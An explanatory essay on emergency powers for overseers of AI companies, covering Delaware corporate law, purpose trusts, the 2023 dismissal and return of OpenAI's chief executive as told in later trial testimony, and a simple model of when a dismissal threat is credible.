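# Break-glass governance: emergency powers for the overseers of AI companies

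## What is an emergency oversight power, and why is it hard to design?

An emergency oversight power is a legal right to intervene in a company when its managers endanger its public purpose. The holder may dismiss the chief executive, replace directors or halt the release of a product. Most companies do without such a power because shareholders and the directors they elect already remove managers who lose them money. Some developers of advanced AI have given emergency powers to people who own no shares, reasoning that an owner may profit from conduct that puts the public at risk. In what follows, "overseers" are the people who hold the power, whether as directors, trustees or committee members, and "operators" are the executives and staff who run the company and usually own its shares or options.

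Suppose an AI company is nine days from releasing a new model. A test team finds that the model will help a stranger break into the control systems of a water utility, and that the safeguard against this fails about one time in twenty. The chief executive tells the team to repeat the test after the launch and removes the result from the board's papers. Several senior staff know about this, but their stock options will gain value if the launch goes well, as will the shares of the investors on the board. Only five overseers could act without risking their own money or jobs, because they own nothing in the company and work elsewhere. They could remove the chief executive by the evening, but they don't know that anything is wrong because they rely on what he sends them.

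Even if an engineer calls an overseer with a concern, the overseers have only a few days to decide whether to believe her, and someone has to be ready to run the company immediately afterward.

### The borrowed term

Security writers call this kind of exceptional access "break-glass". *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, traces the name to fire alarms labelled with the instruction to break the glass in an emergency. In a computer system, a break-glass mechanism lets an engineer bypass the usual checks on who may do what. Engineers may need this when a faulty update locks everyone out, including the people who could fix the update.

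Barrett and colleagues would restrict such access to very few people, normally the team responsible for keeping the service running, and in some systems to particular rooms with their own physical locks. Somebody should monitor every use, and the team should test the mechanism regularly so that it works in an emergency. Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* requires the security office to confirm that the emergency is real before it grants access. Staff must log all actions, review them within 24 hours and change the credentials immediately after use.

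Some of the engineers' experience also applies to companies. Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become routine without serious review, and they treat repeated use for the same task as a sign that the ordinary tools need fixing. Similarly, overseers who threaten dismissal every year probably lack some lesser power, such as a right to see test results or delay a launch. Choosing a reviewer is also difficult. A colleague understands what happened but may be a friend of the person under review, while an outside auditor may want to be hired again. Requiring a second person to approve an action also has little value if that person cannot refuse a manager who asks in person.

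The analogy breaks down because a server accepts commands from anyone with the right credential, while a company's employees can refuse an instruction, resign, or follow the dismissed executive to a competitor. The mechanism also cannot be tested properly, because a board can rehearse a dismissal on paper but cannot dismiss its chief executive just to see whether the procedure works.

### Who may dismiss whom

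In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect and remove directors, and directors appoint and dismiss officers, including the chief executive. The details vary by state. Delaware's rules matter most here because they govern Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and many other American companies.

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs its management, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) provides otherwise. Section 142(b) leaves the choice of officers and their terms to the bylaws or the board, and has no rule on who may remove them.

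That gap led to a lawsuit over Westech Capital, a financial firm. John Gorman could vote a majority of its stock and wanted to remove its chief executive. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, a law firm's commentary, describes the usual route: a majority shareholder elects friendly directors, who then remove the officer. A voting agreement stopped Gorman from electing a majority of the board, so he wrote a bylaw letting shareholders dismiss officers directly and immediately used it to put himself in the job. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), Vice Chancellor John Noble of the Delaware Court of Chancery struck the bylaw down. He reasoned that shareholders may use bylaws to set the procedure by which a board decides, but that dismissing a chief executive is a substantive business decision, and a board that cannot control who holds the post can hardly set a long-term strategy.

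The ruling may not have settled the question. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a later Delaware case in which the court again treated the removal of executives as a core function of the board. The court accepted that the charter or the bylaws could limit that function, but a stockholders' agreement could not. It also suggested, despite *Gorman*, that a bylaw of this kind might be valid. An emergency power is therefore safest in the charter and weakest in a side contract among investors.

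Under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the voting shares may normally remove any director, with or without cause. If the board's members serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter may also let one class of shares elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. If a special class elects four of a board's seven directors, whoever holds that class can replace those four for any reason, even if the class is a single share with almost no economic value. The holder cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, however. It has to choose directors who will, and those directors must use their own judgment.

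In Delaware, directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 Court of Chancery decision, for this rule. A board that dismisses its chief executive may therefore still have him as a director, unless his board seat depended on that job.

Minor procedural rules can matter a great deal in an emergency. Unless the charter or bylaws restrict it further, a Delaware board may act without a meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically. When the chief executive is a director, this includes him, so colleagues who want to dismiss him without his consent must hold a meeting. At Westech, two directors tried to do so by telephone in February 2015. Before they could vote on the dismissal, the chief executive and two allies voted to adjourn. The two directors reconvened on another line and voted by themselves,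 and that vote became another issue in the litigation.

A nonprofit can have no shareholders. It may have members who vote in their place, or it may have none. In California, a nonprofit has no members unless its articles or bylaws provide for them (FindLaw, *California Code, Corporations*). Without members, decisions that would otherwise need their approval need only the board's. Such a board can choose its own successors and is free from investors, but nobody outside it has a vote to correct it.

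In startups with venture capital, by contrast, investors take board seats along with preferred shares and often hold most of the votes (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Through the board, they influence the hiring and firing of senior management. These investors have the removal power and use it, but they also have money at stake in the launch.

### Companies and trusts with a stated purpose

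One response is to change directors' legal duties by making the company a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* sets out this duty. Section 365(b) protects directors by treating their duties to the company and its shareholders as satisfied if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

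A Delaware judge applied that protection in *Drakes Landing* in July 2026, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two of its lenders offered a rescue that could raise their holding from about 25 to about 85 per cent, at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that approved it. In an ordinary company, a sale of control triggers the *Revlon* standard, which requires directors to follow a process reasonably designed to get the best available price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this standard doesn't apply to PBC directors, because they have a duty to balance several interests. He dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs conceded that the committee was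 disinterested and attacked only its search for a better deal. They never alleged that it had failed to inform itself about the public benefit or the other people affected.

Directors who dismiss a commercially successful chief executive for hiding a hazard can therefore defend the loss to shareholders as part of the balance. But MPower's committee had hired advisers and invited other financiers to inspect the company's papers. A board that acts overnight on one engineer's word would find it harder to show that it was informed.

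The PBC form also does little to protect the public it is meant to benefit. Under section 365(b), directors owe those people no duty. Under section 367, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the stock may sue to enforce the balancing requirement (in a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less). The form lets a board put safety first but gives nobody outside the company a way to make it do so, so much depends on who picks the directors.

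A purpose trust can do the picking. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, in the copy at CounselStack, makes such a trust valid as long as its purpose is not impossible to attain. The trust's terms or the Court of Chancery appoint an enforcer in place of beneficiaries. The terms may give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust, so the drafters largely decide who can challenge the trustees. A purpose trust can hold the special class of shares described above, as Anthropic's does. Those shares carry only a very small financial claim, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as the company's outside counsel.

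### Four conditions and three ways to fail

The five overseers in the opening example need more than the legal right to intervene. They must learn of the danger in time to prevent it, and be willing to act on incomplete evidence and face a public fight. They must also leave behind a company that still functions, with staff who stay, suppliers who keep providing computing power and investors who honour their commitments. If the company falls apart, its researchers may carry on the same work for a competitor with fewer scruples.

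Economists separate formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A single paragraph in a charter can give overseers formal authority, but real authority depends on information and other people's cooperation, and the operators have more of both.

The power fails if any one of the four conditions fails. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time. In practice they are surely not independent. Overseers who expect the staff to revolt will be slower to act, and operators who have watched them hesitate will have less reason to share information with them.

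The most common failure may be that the overseers never use the power. This is hard to detect from outside, since a company with vigilant overseers and no emergencies looks the same as one whose overseers miss every emergency. They may also misuse the power, by dismissing an honest executive over a misread test or by letting one faction cite safety to win a commercial dispute. Gorman's bylaw had nothing to do with safety, but it shows how easily a removal power can be used in a fight for control. Finally, the overseers may use the power and then have their decision reversed. According to Fan and Nguyen, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within five days.

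Measures that prevent one failure tend to make another more likely. A lower standard of proof reduces the risk of inaction but increases the risk of mistakes. Long consultation with staff and investors might prevent a reversal, but it also gives a chief executive time to organise against the vote.

### What disinterest costs

In Delaware law, a director is disinterested in a transaction if she is not a party to it and has neither a material interest in it nor a material relationship with someone who does. An interest is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict when a PBC director balances stockholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of others it affects. The overseers of AI companies are supposed to meet a stricter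 test, which is that they have no financial stake in the company that the decision could raise or lower. From here on, "disinterested" has this stricter meaning.

The case for the stricter test is that a million dollars in options may bias even an honest director against the engineer's evidence. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor of corporate governance, argued after the OpenAI affair that a company serious about a social purpose must constrain both investors and executives. According to Board Agenda, he uses the phrase "amoral drift", from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, to describe how the profit motive wears down unusual governance structures, and says that no corporate planner has yet found a design that prevents it.

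Tallarita also doubts that independence is enough, because a director with no reason to favour profit may still lack a reason to put in long hours reading safety evaluations. He suggests incentives tied to the social goal and outside scrutiny of board decisions. Overseers can have biases unrelated to money, such as an old friendship with the chief executive or a reputation staked on a theory of AI risk.

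The larger drawback of overseers with no stake in the company is that they usually know less about it, since most people with a stake work there or follow it closely. Overseers without a stake depend on reports that operators write. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on such reports, so the overseers whom the chief executive deceived would probably escape liability, but the model would still be released in nine days.

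Bringing in experts helps, but Tallarita sees a danger there too. He wants directors to have "cognitive distance", meaning that they see the risks differently from the people who build the systems, and he suspects that the board that dismissed Altman had too little of it because so many of its members were AI specialists. This is a conjecture about one board, and I find his advice hard to reconcile with the need to judge a technical dispute within days, because an outsider with that much distance might not understand what the engineer was telling her.

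Disinterested overseers also give up influence. An investor can offer or withhold new money, and a founder can promise staff that their options will recover. Disinterested overseers can do neither. When they dismiss someone, they ask several hundred people to accept a loss that the overseers themselves will not share.

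## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and he had his job back by the following Wednesday. Many of the company's roughly 770 employees held shares and were waiting for a tender offer, in which an outside investor buys stock from existing holders at a fixed price. The investment firm Thrive Capital planned to lead the offer at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

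Formally, neither the staff nor the investors had any say in who ran the company. A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the for-profit business in which both held stakes, and no shareholder elected the nonprofit's directors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it could resist pressure from investors. But it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

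She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which has produced most of the first-hand evidence about the dismissal. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, describes thousands of pages of evidence that became public in January 2026, including parts of the sworn depositions of Altman, Brockman and several former directors. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury decided against Musk on 18 May 2026. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn to profit, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right about Altman. The witnesses spoke under oath, but about two years or more after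 the events, and they answered only what the lawyers chose to ask.

### Six directors and four votes

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year. Of the six who remained, Altman and Brockman ran the company, Brockman also chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and McCauley, worked elsewhere. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Toner was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called these three independent and noted that independent directors held no equity.

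Directors of a Delaware company with shareholders cannot remove one another, but the 2016 bylaws of OpenAI's nonprofit let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without notice or a meeting. The four directors, a majority of the six-member board, could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board, and Altman as chief executive, without telling either man beforehand. Because they didn't need a meeting, nobody could stop them by adjourning one, as Westech's chief executive had done.

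Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, which *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces in part, he testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures gave him that majority. If the board had still had nine directors, he would have needed five votes.

The three disinterested directors needed Sutskever's vote, because three of six is one short of a majority. Sutskever, however, was an operator, and Heath puts his vested OpenAI shares (those he already owned outright) at $4 billion at the time of the dismissal. He testified that he was not worried about losing them that weekend, but his lawyer stopped him from giving a figure for the holding. He also said that he still had a stake in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his legal fees, so his evidence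 calls for some caution, whichever side it favors.

### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she "was used to the board not being" informed about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She had already said publicly in May 2024 that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

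None of these episodes alone led to the dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), Toner told the court that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described repeated crises caused by his conduct and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. She said the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

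The most direct evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who worked with Altman every day. In recorded testimony she complained of his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). In one example, she testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the internal board that reviewed new models for safety before release. Asked whether he had told the truth, she answered "no", as Futurism's *Under Oath* recounts. A memo Sutskever wrote for the directors appears to describe the same episode and identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

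If Murati's account is right, the false statement mattered even if GPT-4 Turbo was safe, because the outside directors relied on executives for information about such reviews.

### How they prepared

Sutskever talked to Toner about Altman's management and then discussed it with all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He replied with a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever believed dismissing Altman was the right response. He also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

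He sent the memo only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". This is the clearest explanation anyone has given under oath for why the board gave Altman no notice. If Altman had heard that four directors were counting votes, he could have lobbied one of them or called his investors.

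The directors may have had another reason to hurry. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought publishing the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. If she had left and a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the group would have had only three of the six votes. But Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

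Secrecy also made the evidence hard to check. According to Sutskever's deposition transcript, most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who was also the source for several of the memo's claims. He wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever also wrote, on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman about it.

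Sutskever also lacked first-hand knowledge of the safety review. In his memo, he accused Altman of misrepresenting the views of Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, but he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He suggested colleagues for the directors to interview, but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He has since concluded that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

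The independent directors had a little more information. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published account of the affair, reports that Murati had told them of her doubts about Altman's leadership and that Toner kept records of his conduct. The directors also had advisers, whom the lawyers reviewing the dismissal later interviewed. But Toner testified that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, had not pulled their personnel files, and had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial from the courtroom.

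Nor did they find out how the staff would react. Sutskever had expected employees not "to feel strongly either way".

### From Thursday to Wednesday

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November to dismiss Altman and appoint Murati as interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call around noon on Friday, California time, with five to ten minutes' warning. Sutskever then called Brockman, and the public announcement followed.

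The board said in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", that this had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no example. It expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati and predicted a seamless transition. Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job and report to the new chief executive.

Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that evening that three others had followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. At a staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. In an internal memo, the company told employees that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance, the most obvious explanation, but gave no other reason. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues were meanwhile hearing reports that Altman and Brockman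 were phoning employees and calling the decision "an evil coup".

On Saturday, Microsoft and Thrive Capital were trying to get Altman reinstated. Microsoft had committed about $10 billion in cash and computing credits to OpenAI and had received little notice of the dismissal. The directors discussed bringing him back and agreed in principle to resign, but the deadline for a deal passed.

At some point that weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the proposal would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, and that he could not say who had approached whom. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic. He also remembered being "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Toner publicly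 disputed Sutskever's account after the transcript appeared, according to the Marketing AI Institute, though at the trial she said a merger was worth considering among difficult options.

The executives were by now turning against the board. At one meeting, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit otherwise. At a meeting that Sutskever described, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reading is defensible, because the nonprofit existed to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) benefits humanity, whether or not OpenAI built it, but it cannot have persuaded many people whose jobs were at stake.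 Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he did not think these qualified.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire them both, but the directors looked for someone to replace her instead. Two technology executives reportedly declined the job before the directors chose Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

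Text messages show that the board could count on little loyalty from Murati, whom it had just promoted. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that when Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, she wrote "Sam this is very bad". In further messages reported by The Verge (2026), Altman offered to walk away if that would help. Murati told him that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, that they wanted a new chief executive that night, and that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". She also described Shear as a "rando twitch guy".

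By Monday Altman and Brockman had agreed to join Microsoft, where Altman would run a new AI research team. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023), written that morning, treated the move as complete. Microsoft's offer extended to other employees, and Altman later told his staff that its leaders had been "ready to welcome all of us". On the same day 745 of about 770 employees (97 per cent) signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Murati signed it. Sutskever also signed, although this meant calling for his own resignation, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He testified that he did this to keep the company from being destroyed.

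The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman became chief executive again and accepted an investigation into his conduct, but neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat. Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms to staff eight days later in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, and added that Microsoft would send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers. The tender offer also went ahead.

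### Why the board explained so little

The directors had dozens of pages of material but never gave the staff an explanation they could check. None of the testimony fully explains why. The most likely reason is that most of the screenshots came from Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive. Publishing her private complaints about Altman would have exposed her to people who wanted him back and made it harder for her to lead.

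A second difficulty was that the case against Altman could not fit into a press release. Sutskever had set out to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence", and a year of contradictory remarks to different colleagues was harder to explain than a single forged document would have been. Some of the evidence was also hearsay, and publishing an unchecked claim about why Altman left an earlier job could have led to a lawsuit.

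These reasons may justify holding back the memo, but they don't justify giving no example. Toner's complaint about ChatGPT's launch didn't depend on a confidential source, because the directors were the witnesses. Employees could have judged whether it was serious.

### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full findings.

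WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. It found that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors believed that dismissing him would ease the company's internal management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying important stakeholders in advance, fully investigating, or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

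That last finding means only that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had the discretion to do so, and its summary contains no finding that the decision was wrong or that Altman had been candid. Taylor told reporters that, according to the review, the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024).

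WilmerHale also found that the board's decision was not prompted by concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its research, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. This appears to conflict with Murati's testimony about the skipped safety review and with Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information. The finding and their accounts can both be true if the directors were worried about Altman's truthfulness about safety, and not about any particular model. This distinction may matter less to overseers than to lawyers, because overseers who are misled about safety reviews will not know which models to worry about.

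The review has weaknesses that outsiders cannot correct. Taylor and Summers had no part in the dismissal, but they joined the board through the deal that restored Altman, and a finding against him would have undone that deal. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he felt too far removed from the process to judge the investigation. Because OpenAI published only a summary, outsiders cannot tell which allegations WilmerHale tested or how it assessed Sutskever's memo.

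### Three explanations for the reversal

The WilmerHale findings most support the view that the board prepared badly. The directors did not interview the people the memo named, and Sutskever guessed wrong about the staff. The board chose an interim chief executive who, within two days, was trying to bring Altman back. With a few checked examples ready on Friday afternoon, the board might have persuaded some employees to wait for an investigation. Only four senior people resigned that day. After Shear was appointed on Sunday, dozens more announced they would leave, and on Monday almost everyone threatened to. The employees held the same shares on Friday as on Monday, so something else must have changed, and three days without an explanation may be one reason.

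But poor preparation does not explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the letter, because both already knew the board's reasons. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors had taken her through their case, which Sutskever had written. Better preparation would also have been risky, because every extra interview would have given Altman another chance to find out.

Another explanation is that the directors had formal authority, while real authority lay with the staff, the investors and Microsoft. The dismissal could be overturned without a court because the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them with little interruption to their work. The nonprofit would then have had full legal control of a company with almost no staff, and so would have controlled very little.

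Rosie Campbell, whose first concern was safety, worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI and signed the letter. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, she testified that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Once enough people seemed ready to leave, keeping Altman looked like the safer course even to employees who may have shared the board's worries about him.

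The tender offer fits this account too, though nobody can say how many of the 745 people who signed the letter did so for the money rather than out of loyalty, fear for a project, or pressure from colleagues. Nearly all the employees stood to lose if the company collapsed. Sutskever had billions at stake and denied that they influenced him.

However, the directors obtained an investigation, kept one of their number on the new board, and kept Altman and Brockman off it. They also held out through a weekend of pressure and appointed a second chief executive against the wishes of most of the company. This suggests that staff and investors did not hold all the real authority and that the directors still had something to bargain with. Perhaps Altman's side simply needed their signatures for a quick and lawful return. The structure also fails to explain why the staff united behind Altman, when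 the board's first choice to replace him was a respected colleague who already led research, products and safety.

The board may have been wrong about Altman. His defenders can point out that nobody gave him a chance to answer, that the memo against him relied heavily on one executive, and that its author never checked its most damaging claims. He had built a company that its staff plainly wanted to keep, and after receiving WilmerHale's findings, the new board unanimously declared him and Brockman the right leaders. OpenAI's lawyers also hinted at a non-financial bias when they questioned Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about a former leader of it who had married one of Anthropic's founders. Sutskever knew only vaguely of the association, and nothing he said shows that it affected her vote.

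The directors' defenders can reply that a chief executive who misleads a nonprofit's board undermines the only body that can hold him to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial. He testified that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission and should not tolerate incomplete information from him. He added that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without the required review and lied about it, the board could not accept that, even if the model proved safe. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts they still had to prove. But Murati has since sworn to one of the central allegations from her own knowledge. When asked, Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the safety-review episode.

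Even if the board had misjudged Altman, that would not explain the reversal. Most of the people who forced it had never seen the evidence against him, so we can infer little from their letter about whether that evidence was good. Sutskever and Murati had seen it, and nothing in their later testimony, in which Sutskever spoke of saving the company, suggests that they changed sides because they had come to think Altman honest.

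The second explanation fits the record best, though the first made matters worse. Microsoft's offer and the employees' freedom to leave gave Altman's supporters the means to reverse the decision. By staying silent, the board then lost whatever patience the staff might have had. It is much less certain that a well-prepared board would have prevailed. It might have kept some employees from signing, but it would still have faced a supplier ready to hire them all.

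### What happened to the board and the safety teams

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board as a result of the settlement. Its limits on Altman did not last. He rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months after his return, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for employees, and created a board committee on its mission and strategy. The published list of reforms does not cover how directors might keep the company running if they dismissed a chief executive again.

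Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati in September. The timing alone does not show that Altman's return drove them out. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati's trial evidence, as reported, covers her time under Altman and does not include her reason for leaving.

OpenAI also dissolved two safety teams in 2024. The Superalignment Team worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and Campbell's AGI Readiness Team studied the risks of such systems and how to reduce them. Staff could apply for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left, as did about half of her team. She told the jury that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without that work. She was also concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those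 they replaced.

Her testimony is stronger evidence of the order of events than of their cause. She described a shift from research towards commercial products over the years she worked at OpenAI, and the release of ChatGPT a year before the dismissal had given the company strong reasons to make that shift. The change of directors may have made it easier to close the teams, since the people most likely to object had gone. But the old board might not have prevented the closures. Its members had found out about ChatGPT from social media, and they could also have found out about a reorganisation only after it had happened.

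## When is a threat of dismissal credible?

A threat of dismissal restrains a chief executive only if he believes that the overseers would carry it out and that the dismissal would last. A legal right to dismiss him is not enough, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

### Formal and real authority

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). The paper models a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as its chief executive. Each can put effort into learning which of several projects is worth pursuing. The principal can always overrule the agent, but if she has learned nothing, she does better to approve his proposal, because she might pick something worse by herself. He then has real authority, although she still has formal authority.

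Suppose that overseers find out the facts for themselves in 20 per cent of decisions, and executives in 90 per cent. The executives then get their way whenever they are informed and the overseers are not, which is 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Overload and urgency raise this figure by leaving the overseers less time to investigate. Executives may also prefer to keep the overseers uninformed. In the model, an executive volunteers information only if the share of his private benefit that he expects to keep under the overseers' preferred choice is greater than his own chance of being informed. An executive who knows the facts 90 per cent of the time would therefore speak up only if he expected the overseers' choice to give him more than nine-tenths of the private benefit he would get from his own.

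Ignorance cannot fully explain the reversal at OpenAI, however, because the directors lost control only after they had made their decision, when the staff threatened to leave. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the agent cannot quit, and he has no need to, because no decision the principal would make leaves him worse off than doing nothing. They note that quitting becomes relevant once the principal's choice can impose a substantial loss on him. They also cite Herbert Simon's older definition, in which a boss has authority only within the "area of acceptance" that the worker permits. For many of OpenAI's employees, dismissing Altman was evidently outside that area.

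Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who delegates decisions and can take back control, but loses a lot by doing so, as a legislature does when it impeaches a president. She steps in only when she would lose more by leaving the agent alone. Overseers with an emergency power are in much the same position, except that they may suffer the loss and still fail to regain control.

### The board's decision and the executive's

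A small model with invented numbers shows what this risk does to the threat. Let B be the value of a dismissal that holds, C the cost of one that others reverse, and p the chance that it holds. Doing nothing counts as zero. The board expects to gain pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive only if

p > C / (B + C).

With B = 10 and C = 30, the board needs p to be above 0.75. If it can cut C to 10, the threshold falls to 0.5. A more serious danger also lowers the threshold by raising B, since there is more harm to prevent. With B = 90 and C = 30, p only needs to be above 0.25.

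Disinterested overseers have no shares to lose, but C can still be large for them. They may lose their seats in a reversal, which may also leave the company with weaker oversight than if they had done nothing.

The executive weighs his gain from a breach, such as hiding a test result before a launch, against his expected loss. Let G be his gain, q the chance that the board detects the breach, p the chance that an attempt to dismiss him succeeds for good, and D his loss if it does. The threat deters him only if the board would act and q × p × D is greater than G. If G = 5, D = 20 and q = 0.5, then p must be greater than 0.5.

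| Chance that the dismissal holds (p) | Executive's expected loss if the board acts | Result when a reversal costs 30 | Result when a reversal costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | Board acts; breach deterred | Board acts; breach deterred |
| 0.6 | 6 | Board does not act; no deterrence | Board acts; breach deterred |
| 0.4 | 4 | Board does not act; no deterrence | Board does not act; no deterrence |

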